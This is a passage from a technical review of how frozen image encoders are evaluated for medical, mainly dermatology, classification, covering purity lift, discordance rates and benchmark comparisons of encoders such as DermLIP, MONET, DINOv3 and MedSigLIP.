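Lift is purity minus chance purity. If purity is 0.60 and chance purity is 0.38, the lift is 0.22. On HAM10000, where two thirds of the images are nevi, chance purity is about 0.48, so the same purity of 0.60 would be a lift of only 0.12. Kunwor and colleagues' cancer-trained encoder had a lift of 0.42 on the kind of images it was trained on and 0.06 on unfamiliar skin conditions.

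Lift corrects for the effect of class shares on the chance level, but common classes still dominate the average. In the three-class example, class purities of 0.76, 0.60 and 0.20 also average to 0.60 when weighted by class share. The rarest class would then be no purer than chance, which could not be seen from the overall lift of 0.22.

### Why clusters and probes can disagree

Take two independent properties, s and t, as in the earlier worked example, but let the encoder output

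z₁ = 10s + noise

z₂ = 2t + noise

with the same noise as before. With two centres, k-means looks for the split that leaves images as close as possible to their centre. Splitting by s leaves an average squared distance of about 6, while splitting by t leaves about 102. The algorithm therefore splits by s, and its clusters have no relation to t. Yet a linear probe for t can ignore z₁ and check the sign of z₂, which gives an accuracy of Φ(2), or 98%.

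When a dataset mixes photographs from phones and dermatoscopes, k-means can group the images by camera rather than by diagnosis. The clusters then match the diagnoses poorly, even though the encoder's features may still contain information about the diagnosis.

Neighbour purity and k-means give different results here. In a large sample, an image and its nearest neighbours usually have the same values of s and t, so neighbour purity for t is about 97%. Both values of t occur in each of the two clusters, but images with different values lie in separate parts of the cluster.

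Irrelevant features can lower neighbour purity, however. If we add 1,000 features of pure noise, each with a standard deviation of 1, to z₂ alone, two images with different values of t are still further apart on average than two with the same value, but random differences in the noise features make up most of the distance. In a collection of 1,000 images, the purity of the ten nearest neighbours falls from about 97% to about 64%, where chance is 50%. A linear head can give the noise features small weights. Even a crude head that weights each feature by the difference between the two class averages in those 1,000 images would be about 96% accurate on new images. Kunwor and colleagues did not correct for this effect, although one of their encoders produced four times as many features as another.

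High neighbour purity does not guarantee an accurate probe either. In the earlier example where the texture depends on whether two numbers are equal, images at the same point all have the same label. Neighbour purity is therefore 100%, but logistic regression learns nothing from the two numbers.

### Clusters in natural images

Nguyen and Kornblith tested what makes clusters of image features match the true classes. They sorted ImageNet classes into broad groups of four, such as birds or furniture, and trained networks on the group labels only. They then clustered the features within each group and compared the clusters with the four original classes.

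The subclasses formed much clearer clusters when Nguyen and Kornblith assigned them to broad groups at random, so that one label might cover a bird and a chair. AMI was low but above zero with natural groups and rose substantially with random ones, most of all near the end of the network. They suggest that a network can recognise all birds by the features birds share, but has to learn separate features for birds and chairs. By the same logic, an encoder trained to recognise "benign" lesions might keep moles and warts apart while mixing different kinds of mole.

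Nguyen and Kornblith also clustered images from four other collections: flowers, aerial views of land, cars, and breeds of cats and dogs. Networks trained on subclass labels did clearly better than those trained on broad labels on just one collection, the cats and dogs, many of whose breeds are also ImageNet classes.

The choice of clustering algorithm also affects the result. On one of the training sets, k-means and Ward's method both gave a cluster purity of 0.368. Ward's method starts with single images and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds the least spread. Single linkage, which merges the clusters with the closest pair of images, gave 0.268 on the same features, where the lowest possible value with four subclasses of equal size is 0.25. A poor clustering score may therefore reflect the algorithm more than the encoder.

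Clusters also varied between networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Each network's clusters matched the true subclasses about equally well, but in most layers they contained different images. A hospital that finds an unexpected cluster of rash images should therefore check whether it appears with another encoder before treating it as a new subtype.

Nguyen and Kornblith found that a vision transformer formed weaker clusters than ResNet-50, but this is little evidence about large pretrained transformers such as DINOv3. They trained theirs from scratch on fewer than 70,000 images, and it was also less accurate than ResNet-50 on the broad classes it was trained to predict (81.3% compared with 92.2%).

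A larger comparison shows how the effect of pretraining labels changes with distance from the pretraining data. In *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders*, Lowe, Haurum and colleagues (2024) clustered 26 datasets using encoders pretrained only on ImageNet, some with its labels and others by self-supervision. The table shows differences in AMI, in percentage points. The second column compares self-supervised encoders with supervised ones. The third shows how AMI changed after Lowe and colleagues fine-tuned the self-supervised encoders on the ImageNet labels and froze them again.

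| Images to cluster | Self-supervised minus supervised | Change after fine-tuning on ImageNet labels |
|---|---|---|
| Similar images and classes to ImageNet's | −9.8 | +11.1 |
| ImageNet classes in altered images or artworks | −7.5 | +8.1 |
| Similar photographs, new classes | −10.7 | +11.0 |
| Faces, textures, satellite images, digits, tumour tissue and others | +4.1 | −5.8 |

These averages leave out one self-supervised method, masked autoencoding, which produces poor features for whole images without fine-tuning. Lowe and colleagues also left out DINOv2, because its pretraining data overlap with most of the test collections. Labels helped on collections close to ImageNet and hurt on those far from it, which fits the idea that supervised training discards differences that don't help with its own classes. But the last group is very mixed, so its average may not apply to any particular medical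 task.

The photographs of house numbers that Lowe and colleagues clustered resemble the example of s and t. When they inspected the clusters, the images were grouped more by the colour and font of the digits than by which digit was shown. This grouping was reasonable, but it did not match the labels.

Finer classes were also harder to recover. The iNaturalist collection labels every plant and animal at seven levels, from kingdom to species. The clusters matched the broad levels well, but at species level they explained at most 10% of the entropy in the labels. The DINOv3 linear probe described earlier identified species in the same collection with 89.8% accuracy. DINOv3 is a much stronger encoder, so the difference between clustering and probing explains only part of this contrast.

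### Nearest-neighbour accuracy as a substitute for a probe

Nearest-neighbour accuracy agrees with probe accuracy more closely than clustering does. Nguyen and Kornblith compared ImageNet networks trained with nine different losses or regularisation methods. In earlier work on the same networks, ordinary cross-entropy had given the best features for other datasets, with both linear probes and nearest neighbours. But several alternatives gave better clusters, particularly for cats and dogs.

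Melodia (2026), in *Learning Transfers*, ranked 14 encoders trained as ImageNet classifiers, including both convolutional networks and vision transformers, by the accuracy of a linear probe and by several scores that need less computation. The task was to sort CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, into its 20 broader classes. Melodia compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of encoders that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

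For accuracy with 20 nearest neighbours, τ was 0.91 (95% interval 0.75 to 1), so the two rankings placed about 87 of the 91 pairs of the 14 encoders in the same order. For the silhouette score, which compares an image's average distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group, τ was 0.74.

The agreement was much weaker on COIL-100, which shows 100 objects from many angles. τ was 0.51 for identifying the object and 0.01 for identifying the angle. But every encoder identified the object with at least 97% accuracy, and none exceeded 22% on the angle, where guessing gives 12.5%. The encoders hardly differed, so small random errors could change their order. These two results are therefore weak evidence against using nearest neighbours as a substitute.

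Nearest neighbours and a probe can also give almost the same accuracy, as well as the same ranking. *SINCERE* (2023) reports that their accuracy differs by less than 0.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Its encoders had trained on the labels of the same datasets, which pulls images of each class together, so there was no pretraining mismatch. CIFAR-100 is also fairly close to ImageNet. Neither result shows that nearest neighbours can replace a probe on photographs of rashes.

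Some scores need no labels, which would be convenient for a hospital with a large unlabelled archive. Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026) tested seven of them on 260 vision models and six datasets in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*. The most reliable predictor of accuracy was intrinsic dimension, which estimates how many independent directions the features vary in. Even this depended on the network's architecture and training objective, and Arputharaj and colleagues advise caution with all such scores. Another score, the condition number, correlated with the accuracy of their linear probe, but the correlation vanished when they classified by nearest neighbours, so it had apparently measured how well their method of fitting the probe worked rather than how good the features were.

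### The discordance rate

Most findings in medicine are rare, which distorts comparisons between neighbours. *CANDOR* (Tayebi Arasteh, Nebelung and Truhn, 2026) proposes a measure with the same chance level however rare the finding is. The measure, chance-calibrated neighborhood discordance (CANDOR), applies to yes-or-no questions, and an image is positive if it shows the finding.

The calculation starts with images taken in the same way, such as chest X-rays from one hospital in one view. From these it draws a set of positive images and an equally large set of negative ones, with up to 4,000 in each. For a positive image x, let

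c⁺(x) = average cosine similarity to the 5 nearest other positives

c⁻(x) = average cosine similarity to the 5 nearest negatives

The image is discordant if c⁻(x) is larger than c⁺(x). The discordance rate D is the share of positive images that are discordant, so lower is better. For one X-ray of a collapsed lung, for example, the RAD-DINO encoder gave c⁻ = 0.495 and c⁺ = 0.290, so the image was discordant. Its five nearest neighbours were all X-rays of other patients without a collapsed lung.

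If the features contain no information about the finding, D is 1/2, because the positive and negative sets are then two random draws of the same size from the same distribution. Swapping them changes the sign of c⁻ − c⁺ but none of the probabilities, so the difference is as likely to be above zero as below it. Exact ties would lower D slightly, but they almost never occur. When x itself belongs to the positive set, removing it leaves one fewer positive, which raises the chance level to at most 0.501 with sets of 4,000.

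This argument fails if the sets differ in size, because a larger set is more likely to contain a close match by luck. If a finding is present in 1% of images and we use a single nearest neighbour instead of five, then with uninformative features the nearest image is negative 99% of the time, so 99% of positives are discordant.

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found the same distortion in real X-rays. They measured all 132 combinations of 11 encoders and 12 findings in two large collections. When they shuffled the labels to remove any connection with the features, the median rate was 0.996 with all the images and 0.498 with equal sets. With the true labels and all the images, every encoder had a rate between 0.732 and 0.927, which looks worse than guessing. With equal sets, the rates fell to between 0.277 and 0.463.

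Using all the images also made rare findings look harder than common ones. The rank correlation between the rate and the number of positive images was −0.88 with all the images and −0.08 with equal sets. The order of the encoders changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between the two versions. A hospital that only wants to rank encoders on one finding may therefore lose little by using all its images, but it could not use that version to compare findings or tell whether an encoder beats chance.

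The rate was also fairly stable under other choices. The median over the 132 combinations stayed between 0.399 and 0.435 with 1 to 20 neighbours and sets of 250 to 4,000 images. Replacing the class token with the average of the patch tokens changed an encoder's rate by −0.020 to +0.079 and mostly preserved the ranking.

### Trained and untrained encoders on eight tasks

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues applied the measure to 22 encoders and 605,443 images from 20 public datasets. Fourteen of the encoders were domain-specific, seven were general-purpose, and one was an untrained large vision transformer with random weights. They ran each domain-specific encoder only on images from its own field. The table shows discordance rates for the eight tasks. DINOv3-S is the smallest DINOv3 vision transformer, and the general-purpose column gives the lowest rate among all seven such encoders, including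 DINOv3-S.

| Task | Best domain-specific | DINOv3-S | Best general-purpose | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | none tested | 0.059 | 0.045 | 0.436 |
| Aircraft variants | none tested | 0.073 | 0.035 | 0.441 |
| Tumour in tissue tiles | 0.027 | 0.090 | 0.066 | 0.117 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 0.099 | 0.198 | 0.161 | 0.244 |
| Malignant skin lesions | 0.187 | 0.195 | 0.195 | 0.373 |
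| Chest X-rays, 12 findings | 0.277 | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.463 |
| Glaucoma | 0.431 | 0.544 | 0.493 | 0.461 |
| Mass or suspicious calcification in mammograms | none tested | 0.496 | 0.464 | 0.536 |

Comparison with an untrained network shows how much of a low rate comes from pretraining, because even an untrained network gives similar features to images with similar colours and coarse patterns. Those similarities hardly help on birds, where the task is to tell one species from others in the same family. The untrained network's rate on birds is 0.436, against 0.059 for DINOv3-S, so nearly all the separation comes from pretraining.

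On tumour tiles, the untrained network has a rate of 0.117, well below the chance level of 0.5, probably because the colour and density of stained cells separate many of the tiles without any learned features. DINOv3-S is only slightly better, at 0.090. All seven pathology encoders have lower rates than any of the seven general-purpose ones, which agrees with DINOv3's weak results on pathology slides in Liu and colleagues' tests.

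How useful an untrained network is seems to depend on the task and the measure. Lowe and colleagues also clustered images using untrained networks, and the clusters had almost no relation to the labels on any dataset, including one of tumour tissue. That dataset had 32 classes, whereas the tiles only had to be sorted into tumour and non-tumour.

The results for skin images fall between those for birds and tumour tiles. The untrained network has a rate of 0.373, DINOv3-S has 0.195, and DermLIP, the better of the two dermatology encoders, has 0.187. Training therefore makes a large difference, but training on dermatology images seems to add little. The gap between DermLIP and DINOv3-S is about ten of the 1,208 malignant images. MONET, the other dermatology encoder, is slightly worse than DINOv3-S, at 0.202. The three larger DINOv3 encoders are also worse, with rates between 0.206 and 0.225.

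The skin result covers only the separation of malignant from benign lesions in images from Fitzpatrick17k, ISIC 2019 and DDI, not telling one rash from another. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues compared images only within the same dataset, but a dataset can combine several clinics and cameras. If one clinic supplied more of the cancers, even an untrained network could group them by the look of that clinic's images. Near-duplicates in Fitzpatrick17k would have a similar effect if any were in the sample, because almost any encoder places copies close together.

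On chest X-rays, pretraining on the same kind of image matters more. RAD-DINO has the lowest rate, 0.277, followed by two other chest encoders at 0.338 and 0.375. The general-purpose encoders lie between 0.405 and 0.428, not far below the untrained network's 0.463. Within the DINOv3 family, increasing the number of weights 40-fold made almost no difference to the rate.

The pretraining objective may also matter. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained two DINOv3 networks further on the same chest X-rays with three objectives. The average rate was 0.446 after training on image-text pairs, 0.378 after self-supervised contrastive training and 0.329 after training on labels. They say this comparison is too small to be conclusive.

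Glaucoma is the clearest case of a poor discordance rate despite useful features. The median rate over ten encoders is 0.500, which is chance level, and the untrained network has a better rate than all but one of the trained encoders. Yet linear heads on the trained encoders detected glaucoma with AUROCs between 0.639 and 0.717, compared with 0.585 for the untrained network. The trained encoders therefore contain more information about glaucoma, but other differences between eyes probably dominate the distances, as s dominated t in the earlier example. A hospital that rejected an encoder because its rate was near 1/2 could be rejecting a usable one.

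The mammography results are less encouraging. The best of eight encoders has a rate of 0.464, but with only 500 positive images, chance could easily move a rate by 0.02 to 0.04. Even if no encoder separates the images, the lowest of eight rates is more likely to be this low than the rate of one encoder chosen in advance.

The encoder with the lowest discordance rate (D) is also not always the one with the best trained heads. On chest X-rays, average AUROC and D had a rank correlation of −0.855 across the 11 encoders, which is close agreement because a lower D is better. But DenseNet-121, a small convolutional network trained on chest X-rays, had the best heads, while RAD-DINO had the lowest D. The agreement was weaker for individual findings, with an average correlation of 0.513 after reversing the order of D. D takes little computation, since it needs only one pass through the encoder per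 image, so it is useful for shortening a list of candidates. But it still needs labelled images, and a linear probe on the same saved features takes little more computation.

### Discordance and the mistakes of trained heads

A head can classify a discordant image correctly, but it has less room to do so. Suppose a head's score changes by at most L for each unit of distance in feature space. To place a positive image at least m above the cut-off and a negative one at least m below it, the head needs scores that differ by 2m, so the two images must lie at least 2m/L apart. For feature lists of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity. At least one negative is as similar to x as the average c⁻(x), so a head that separates x from that negative must satisfy

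m / L ≤ ½ √(2 − 2c⁻(x))

With c⁻ = 0.95, the right-hand side is 0.16. The head can still separate the two images, but only with a small margin or a steep score, which makes it more sensitive to small changes in the image. This limit depends only on c⁻. If the image is discordant, these negatives are also closer to it than its nearest other positives are.

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tested whether heads make more mistakes on such images. They trained linear heads on 11 encoders for chest X-rays and set each cut-off to detect 80% of the positives in a validation set. On the test images, the heads missed 30.1% of the discordant positives and 16.5% of the other positives. This difference appeared for every encoder and ranged from 3.8 percentage points for the untrained network to 30 for DenseNet-121. The heads also raised false alarms on 67.6% of the negatives that lay closer to the positives,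 compared with 44.1% of the other negatives.

The heads still caught about 70% of the discordant positives, so although discordant images are harder on average, discordance doesn't reliably predict that a head will miss an image.

Different encoders tended to have the same discordant images. In 606 of 660 comparisons, each between two chest encoders on a single finding, the overlap was significantly greater than chance. Some images may be difficult or wrongly labelled, and many of the encoders have related designs, which may also explain some of the overlap. Combining encoders did not solve the problem. In a sample of 20,000 test images, 263 positives were discordant under most of the encoders. A single head missed 42.6% of these on average, and a majority vote of all 11 heads missed 41.8%. Flagging an image whenever any head flagged it cut the misses to 4.9%, but also flagged 88% of the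 negative images.

In practice, a hospital would want to know which new images its head is likely to get wrong. Discordance cannot provide this directly, because calculating it requires the image's true label. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tried a substitute that uses only the labels of the neighbours in the training set. If p is the share of neighbours that are positive, the score is

r = 1 − |2p − 1|

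The value of r is 1 when the neighbours are evenly split and 0 when they all agree. On chest X-rays, r distinguished the head's errors from its correct answers with an average AUROC of 0.522, close to chance. The head's own confidence reached 0.868 on the same images.

The formula explains part of this failure. A positive image surrounded by negatives is a likely miss, but its neighbours all have the same label, so r is 0 and the image looks safe. A second substitute used the head's prediction in place of the true label when comparing the image's similarity to positives and negatives. Its AUROC was higher, at 0.652, but still below the 0.791 for confidence in that test. On skin lesions the gap was smaller, with 0.618 for r and 0.698 for confidence. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tested only these two substitutes, so other ways of using the neighbours might work better.

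They also tested whether the features respond to the diseased area. They took X-rays on which experts had marked a collapsed lung or pneumonia, covered the marked area, and measured the cosine similarity between the features before and after. For the DINOv3 encoders the similarity was between 0.948 and 0.991, so hiding the disease barely changed the output. For RAD-DINO it was 0.622. Encoders whose features changed less tended to have higher discordance rates, with a rank correlation of 0.891.

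That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because some encoders give any two X-rays very similar features, so covering part of the image can't change their output much. After a correction for this, the correlation fell to 0.455, which is not significant with ten encoders. Covering an equal area elsewhere also had about two thirds of the effect of covering the disease. The small response to the marked area fits Muthyala and colleagues' finding that the class token often misses small lesions, but it does not establish that missed lesions are why positive images end up among negative ones.

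## Skin images: three kinds of encoder compared

DermLIP, an encoder for skin images, and the smallest DINOv3 had almost the same discordance rate on malignant skin lesions. A hospital also needs to know how well encoders identify the exact kind of mole or tell eczema from ringworm. The hospital can choose a general-purpose encoder, one pretrained on many kinds of skin image, or one trained only to recognise skin cancer. Encoders such as MedSigLIP, which cover many kinds of medical image, fall between general-purpose and dermatology encoders in how specialised they are.

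### Forty kinds of lesion under the dermatoscope

Yuceyalcin, Yilmaz and Temelkuran (2026), in *A Hierarchical Benchmark of Foundation Models for Dermatology*, compared ten frozen encoders on DERM12345, a collection of 12,345 dermoscopic images from clinics in Türkiye. Each image belongs to one of 40 subclasses, such as lentigo maligna melanoma. The subclasses form 15 main classes, such as melanoma, and the main classes form broader groups. Yuceyalcin and colleagues trained heads on the 40 subclass labels alone, using 9,860 images, and tested them on 2,485 images of other patients. They calculated the probability of each main class or broader group by adding up the probabilities of its subclasses.

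The table gives weighted F1 in percent. Weighted F1 is the average of the classes' F1 scores, with each class weighted by its number of images, so common moles count most. Melanocytic lesions grow from pigment cells and include moles and melanomas. For encoders that came in two sizes, the table shows the size that did better on the 40 subclasses.

| Encoder | Kind | Benign or malignant | Melanocytic or not | 4 groups | 15 main classes | 40 subclasses |
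|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedSigLIP | Medical | 96.4 | 93.9 | 91.7 | 62.3 | 69.8 |
| Derm Foundation | Dermatology | 96.0 | 93.2 | 90.9 | 61.3 | 69.5 |
| MONET | Dermatology | 96.0 | 92.6 | 89.8 | 60.3 | 69.3 |
| DINOv2 | General | 95.6 | 92.6 | 89.7 | 60.1 | 68.0 |
| CLIP | General | 95.8 | 92.1 | 89.4 | 60.4 | 67.8 |
| DINOv3 | General | 95.6 | 92.6 | 89.9 | 60.5 | 66.8 |
| MedImageInsight | Medical | 97.5 | 95.4 | 93.5 | 62.4 | 65.5 |
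| PanDerm | Dermatology | 95.6 | 92.0 | 89.1 | 57.7 | 64.1 |
| ResNet-50 | General | 94.5 | 89.4 | 86.0 | 52.9 | 58.8 |
| BiomedCLIP | Medical | 95.0 | 89.9 | 86.3 | 55.0 | 58.8 |

The kind of images an encoder was pretrained on does not predict its rank well. On the 40 subclasses, Derm Foundation (Google's dermatology encoder) and MONET come within half a point of MedSigLIP, but PanDerm falls below three general-purpose encoders. With 2,485 test images, chance could move a score near 70% by almost 2 points either way, so the order of the top four is uncertain. The test also used the smallest DINOv3 vision transformer but the largest DINOv2 one. A larger version of PanDerm scored 36.7%, far below a ResNet-50, and Yuceyalcin and colleagues suspect that its released weights are faulty.

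MedImageInsight leads at every broad level but ranks only seventh in the table on the 40 subclasses. The head using its features labelled 28% of dysplastic compound nevi, unusual moles that can signal a higher risk of melanoma, as ordinary compound nevi. Yuceyalcin and colleagues suggest that training on captions made the encoder better at capturing broad categories but worse at capturing fine texture. But MedSigLIP, MONET and CLIP were also trained on text and did well on the subclasses.

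The 15-class results also seem wrong. All ten encoders in the table score 3 to 9 points lower on 15 classes than on 40, but scores should rise as the classes become broader, because a head that picks the right subclass will nearly always get the main class right too. The paper does not explain the drop. One possible cause is a mistake in matching subclasses to main classes. Comparing encoders within a column is therefore safer than comparing columns, so MedImageInsight's apparent weakness on fine classes is also less certain.

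Each encoder's score comes from the best of six heads, usually a small neural network. On MedSigLIP's features, the network reached 69.8%, while a support vector machine, a head that separates classes by the widest possible gap, reached only 46.9%. The encoders' ranking can change with the head, although MedSigLIP also scored highest with a linear probe on the last layer in Huang and colleagues' tests on moles.

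Guinea-Pérez's comparison of DINOv2 with SAM2 and MedSAM2 shows that some of these differences mean little. The table gives macro-F1 on the five skin datasets and DINOv2's lead over MedSAM2, with its 95% confidence interval. HAM10000 has seven classes here, and the other tasks have two.

| Dataset | SAM2 | MedSAM2 | DINOv2 | DINOv2's lead over MedSAM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derm7pt | 0.663 | 0.711 | 0.718 | 0.007 (−0.046 to 0.061) |
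| HAM10000 | 0.495 | 0.541 | 0.549 | 0.008 (−0.034 to 0.048) |
| ISIC 2020 | 0.481 | 0.483 | 0.535 | 0.053 (0.043 to 0.063) |
| BCN20000 | 0.557 | 0.579 | 0.584 | 0.005 (−0.036 to 0.046) |
| DERM12345 | 0.825 | 0.802 | 0.850 | 0.048 (−0.054 to 0.115) |

Only the interval for ISIC 2020 excludes zero. MedSAM2 has slightly higher balanced accuracy than DINOv2 on BCN20000 (0.569 against 0.562) and DERM12345 (0.812 against 0.799). On BCN20000, however, DINOv2 has the higher AUROC, by a clearer margin (0.841 against 0.801). Its head ranks the images fairly well, so its balanced accuracy of 0.562 must come mainly from a badly placed cut-off. Macro-F1 therefore partly reflects the cut-off here, which a hospital can change without replacing the encoder.

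MedSAM2 is also a weak test of whether medical pretraining helps with skin images, because it adapts SAM2 to CT, MRI, PET, ultrasound and endoscopy, none of which shows skin lesions.

### Ordinary photographs

The largest comparison that includes ordinary photographs is *A Framework for Evaluating the Efficacy of Foundation Embedding Models in Healthcare* (2024), which covers 80 encoders. Xu, Gui and colleagues trained logistic regression on each encoder's features to separate malignant from benign lesions, using clinic photographs from DDI and dermoscopic images from ISIC 2018. The table gives the average AUROC, in percent, for each kind of encoder.

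| Pretraining | DDI | ISIC 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 60.3 | 81.9 |
| Synthetic images | 66.0 | 86.3 |
| Natural images | 70.3 | 88.3 |
| Natural images with text | 78.7 | 91.8 |
| Dermatology (Derm Foundation and MONET) | 79.9 | 92.5 |

The dermatology encoders score only about 1 point higher than the general image-text encoders. Encoders trained on natural images with text beat those trained on natural images alone by 8.4 points on DDI and 3.5 on ISIC 2018. Xu and colleagues conclude that the text is probably the main reason for this gap, but the groups may also differ in network size and amount of data. Untrained networks also score high on ISIC 2018, which suggests that colour and coarse patterns provide much of the information needed to classify dermoscopic images.

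Results are mixed on diagnoses finer than malignant or benign. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* compares linear probes on MedSigLIP and PanDerm across five collections. MedSigLIP was more accurate on four of them, including 20 conditions from Fitzpatrick17k (66.3% against 64.9%) and a collection of 260 conditions (75.4% against 72.1%). Its largest lead was on eSkinHealth, which covers neglected tropical diseases in West Africa (65.4% against 60.6%). But PanDerm had the higher F1 on eSkinHealth, 59.8 against 42.5. If both F1 scores use the same kind of average, MedSigLIP did well on eSkinHealth mainly on the common conditions.

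The same study tested image-text encoders without labelled images, by matching each photograph to the names of the possible diseases. DermLIP was more accurate than MedSigLIP on Fitzpatrick17k (31.6% against 28.4%) and eSkinHealth (29.3% against 26.5%). MedSigLIP did better on PAD-UFES-20, a set of smartphone photographs that was part of its pretraining data. Accuracy near 30% is too low for diagnosis, so even a hospital with a dermatology encoder needs its own labelled images.

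### A skin cancer encoder on photographs of rashes

Kunwor and colleagues included an encoder fine-tuned only on skin cancer and the growths that resemble it, a kind that these benchmarks lack. They started from a ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights, trained it on eight lesion classes from HAM10000 and ISIC 2019, and removed its classification head. They compared it with DermLIP, MONET and the ViT-B version of DINOv3, all frozen.

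Kunwor and colleagues tested each encoder on three tasks with a new linear probe. The home task used the eight lesion classes. The second used 6,517 SCIN photographs of 3,061 patients, sorted into seven broad categories such as inflammatory, infectious and pigmentary conditions. The third was to separate malignant from benign lesions in DDI, where they also measured the difference in accuracy between the best and worst of three skin-tone groups. The table gives balanced accuracy, except in the purity lift column.

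| Encoder | Home task | SCIN, all training labels | SCIN, ten labels per category | SCIN purity lift | DDI skin-tone gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer-trained ResNet-50 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| DermLIP | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| MONET | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| DINOv3 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

The cancer encoder goes from first on its home task to last on SCIN. The tasks have different numbers of classes, so a fairer comparison rescales each score to

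(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

where chance is 1/8 at home and 1/7 on SCIN. The cancer encoder then falls from 0.57 to 0.08, DermLIP from 0.45 to 0.25, and DINOv3 from 0.39 to 0.20. The other encoders keep about half of their advantage over guessing, and the cancer encoder keeps about a seventh. On SCIN's individual diagnoses, its balanced accuracy was only 0.06.

The home scores may be somewhat too high. ISIC 2019 already contains the HAM10000 images, and the pooled collection's size, 35,346 images, is the sum of the two datasets, so many images appear twice. If copies of the same image were in both the training and test sets, the probes were trained on some of their test images. The cancer encoder was also trained on this collection.

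Low scores on SCIN come partly from the labels, not just the encoders. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) reports that one to three dermatologists reviewed each case and gave up to three possible diagnoses. Some of those diagnoses must be wrong, which limits the accuracy any head can reach. The seven categories also group conditions by cause instead of appearance. For example, ringworm and eczema can both appear as red, scaly patches, but ringworm is infectious and eczema is inflammatory.

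Purity lift and accuracy on SCIN have a correlation of 0.90 across the four encoders. Kunwor and colleagues read this as a sign that the structure already in the features limits what a lightweight head can achieve, though they call the correlation only suggestive. The correlation depends heavily on the cancer encoder, which scores lowest on both measures, and falls to 0.66 across the remaining three encoders. An image's neighbours may also include other photographs of the same patient. The SCIN sample has about two images per patient, so these matches could account for much of a lift as small as 0.06.

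### Why ten labels per category can beat thousands

DermLIP and MONET both scored 0.05 higher on SCIN with a probe trained on ten images per category than with one trained on the full training set. More labels should not normally make a probe worse, and the paper does not explain the result.

Class imbalance is one candidate. Suppose a single feature has mean +1 for a common condition and −1 for a rare one, with a standard deviation of 1 for both, and the common condition is ten times as frequent. A probe trained on equal numbers of each puts its cut-off near 0 and, with enough examples, identifies 84% of both. A probe trained on the natural mix learns that the common condition is more likely to begin with, and moves the cut-off to

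−ln(10) / 2 = −1.15

It then identifies 98% of the common cases but only 44% of the rare ones. Its plain accuracy rises to 93%, while its balanced accuracy falls from 84% to 71%. The ten-label probes were trained on equal numbers of common and rare cases, which favors balanced accuracy. Kunwor and colleagues mention class weighting but don't report the weights they used. Weights that fully offset the imbalance would remove this effect.

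The penalty on large weights could also matter. A penalised probe minimises

Σᵢ ℓᵢ + λ‖w‖²

where ℓᵢ is the loss on image i, w is the list of weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With seven categories, the ten-label probe has 70 training images and the full probe has about 4,500. If λ stays the same, the penalty is about 65 times stronger relative to the loss in the small probe. A stronger penalty can help when labels are noisy and each image has hundreds of features. Kunwor and colleagues used one fixed setting for all the encoders, so a better choice might have raised the full probe's score.

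The difference could also be partly due to chance. In one analysis, Kunwor and colleagues kept only the five categories with at least 50 images, so the other two must have fewer than 50 each. About 30% of the patients were in the test set, so each of these two categories has roughly 15 test images or fewer. Each category contributes a seventh of the balanced accuracy, so classifying one more image correctly in either of the two raises the score by about 0.01, and five images could account for the whole difference.

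These possibilities weaken the paper's claim that ten labels per category recover most of the attainable performance. Attainable performance here means the full probe's performance, but the full probe does worse than a probe trained on 70 images, so it is clearly not the best possible. A hospital with thousands of labelled photographs should use them, after choosing the class weights and the penalty on separate validation images.

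### Breadth against closeness of subject

The most interesting claim in the paper is that an encoder's breadth of pretraining matters more than how close its subject is to the hospital's. The argument runs as follows:

1. If the cancer encoder failed on SCIN because it lacked knowledge of dermatology, an encoder with no dermatology training should do even worse.
2. DINOv3 has no dermatology training, but it did better than the cancer encoder in both accuracy and purity lift.
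3. A lack of dermatology knowledge therefore cannot explain the failure.
4. The order of the four encoders on SCIN instead follows how broad their pretraining was relative to the conditions in SCIN.
5. Narrow training explains this order, because a network that only has to separate melanomas from moles can discard the variation that separates eczema from ringworm.

The argument wrongly treats dermatology knowledge as a single quantity. The cancer encoder was trained on growths seen through a dermatoscope, whereas SCIN consists mostly of rashes photographed with phones. DINOv3's Instagram images may well be closer to SCIN in framing and lighting. The result shows that "trained on skin" is a poor measure of how close an encoder's training data is to SCIN, but it doesn't show that closeness matters little.

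Breadth alone does not predict the order either. DINOv3 learned from 1.689 billion images, while MONET's dermatology training used about 105,000, so DINOv3 should have come first if breadth mattered most. Kunwor and colleagues describe DINOv3 as second-best. That is true of purity lift, where it leads MONET by 0.02, but it is third in accuracy with either number of labels. The small lead in purity is also hard to interpret because the encoders output different numbers of features. The claim about breadth fits these results only if breadth is defined "relative to the target", which makes closeness to the target part of the definition.

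MONET has both advantages because its developers started from CLIP and trained it further on skin images, so its results cannot show which one matters more.

The study also did not test the same ResNet-50 before its cancer training, so we cannot tell how much information that training removed and how much the ImageNet network never had. *Towards Scalable Foundation Models for Digital Dermatology* (Gröger, Gottfrois and colleagues, 2024) compared an ImageNet ResNet-50 with MONET using linear probes on a different set of photographs, Fitzpatrick17k. For the broadest disease groups, macro-F1 was 61.1% with ResNet-50 and 71.2% with MONET. For the most detailed groups, it was 39.7% with ResNet-50 and 55.0% with MONET. These gaps of 10 to 15 points are about as large as the 13-point gap between the cancer encoder and MONET on SCIN. The datasets and measures differ, but much of the cancer encoder's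 weakness on rashes could come from starting with an ordinary ResNet-50.

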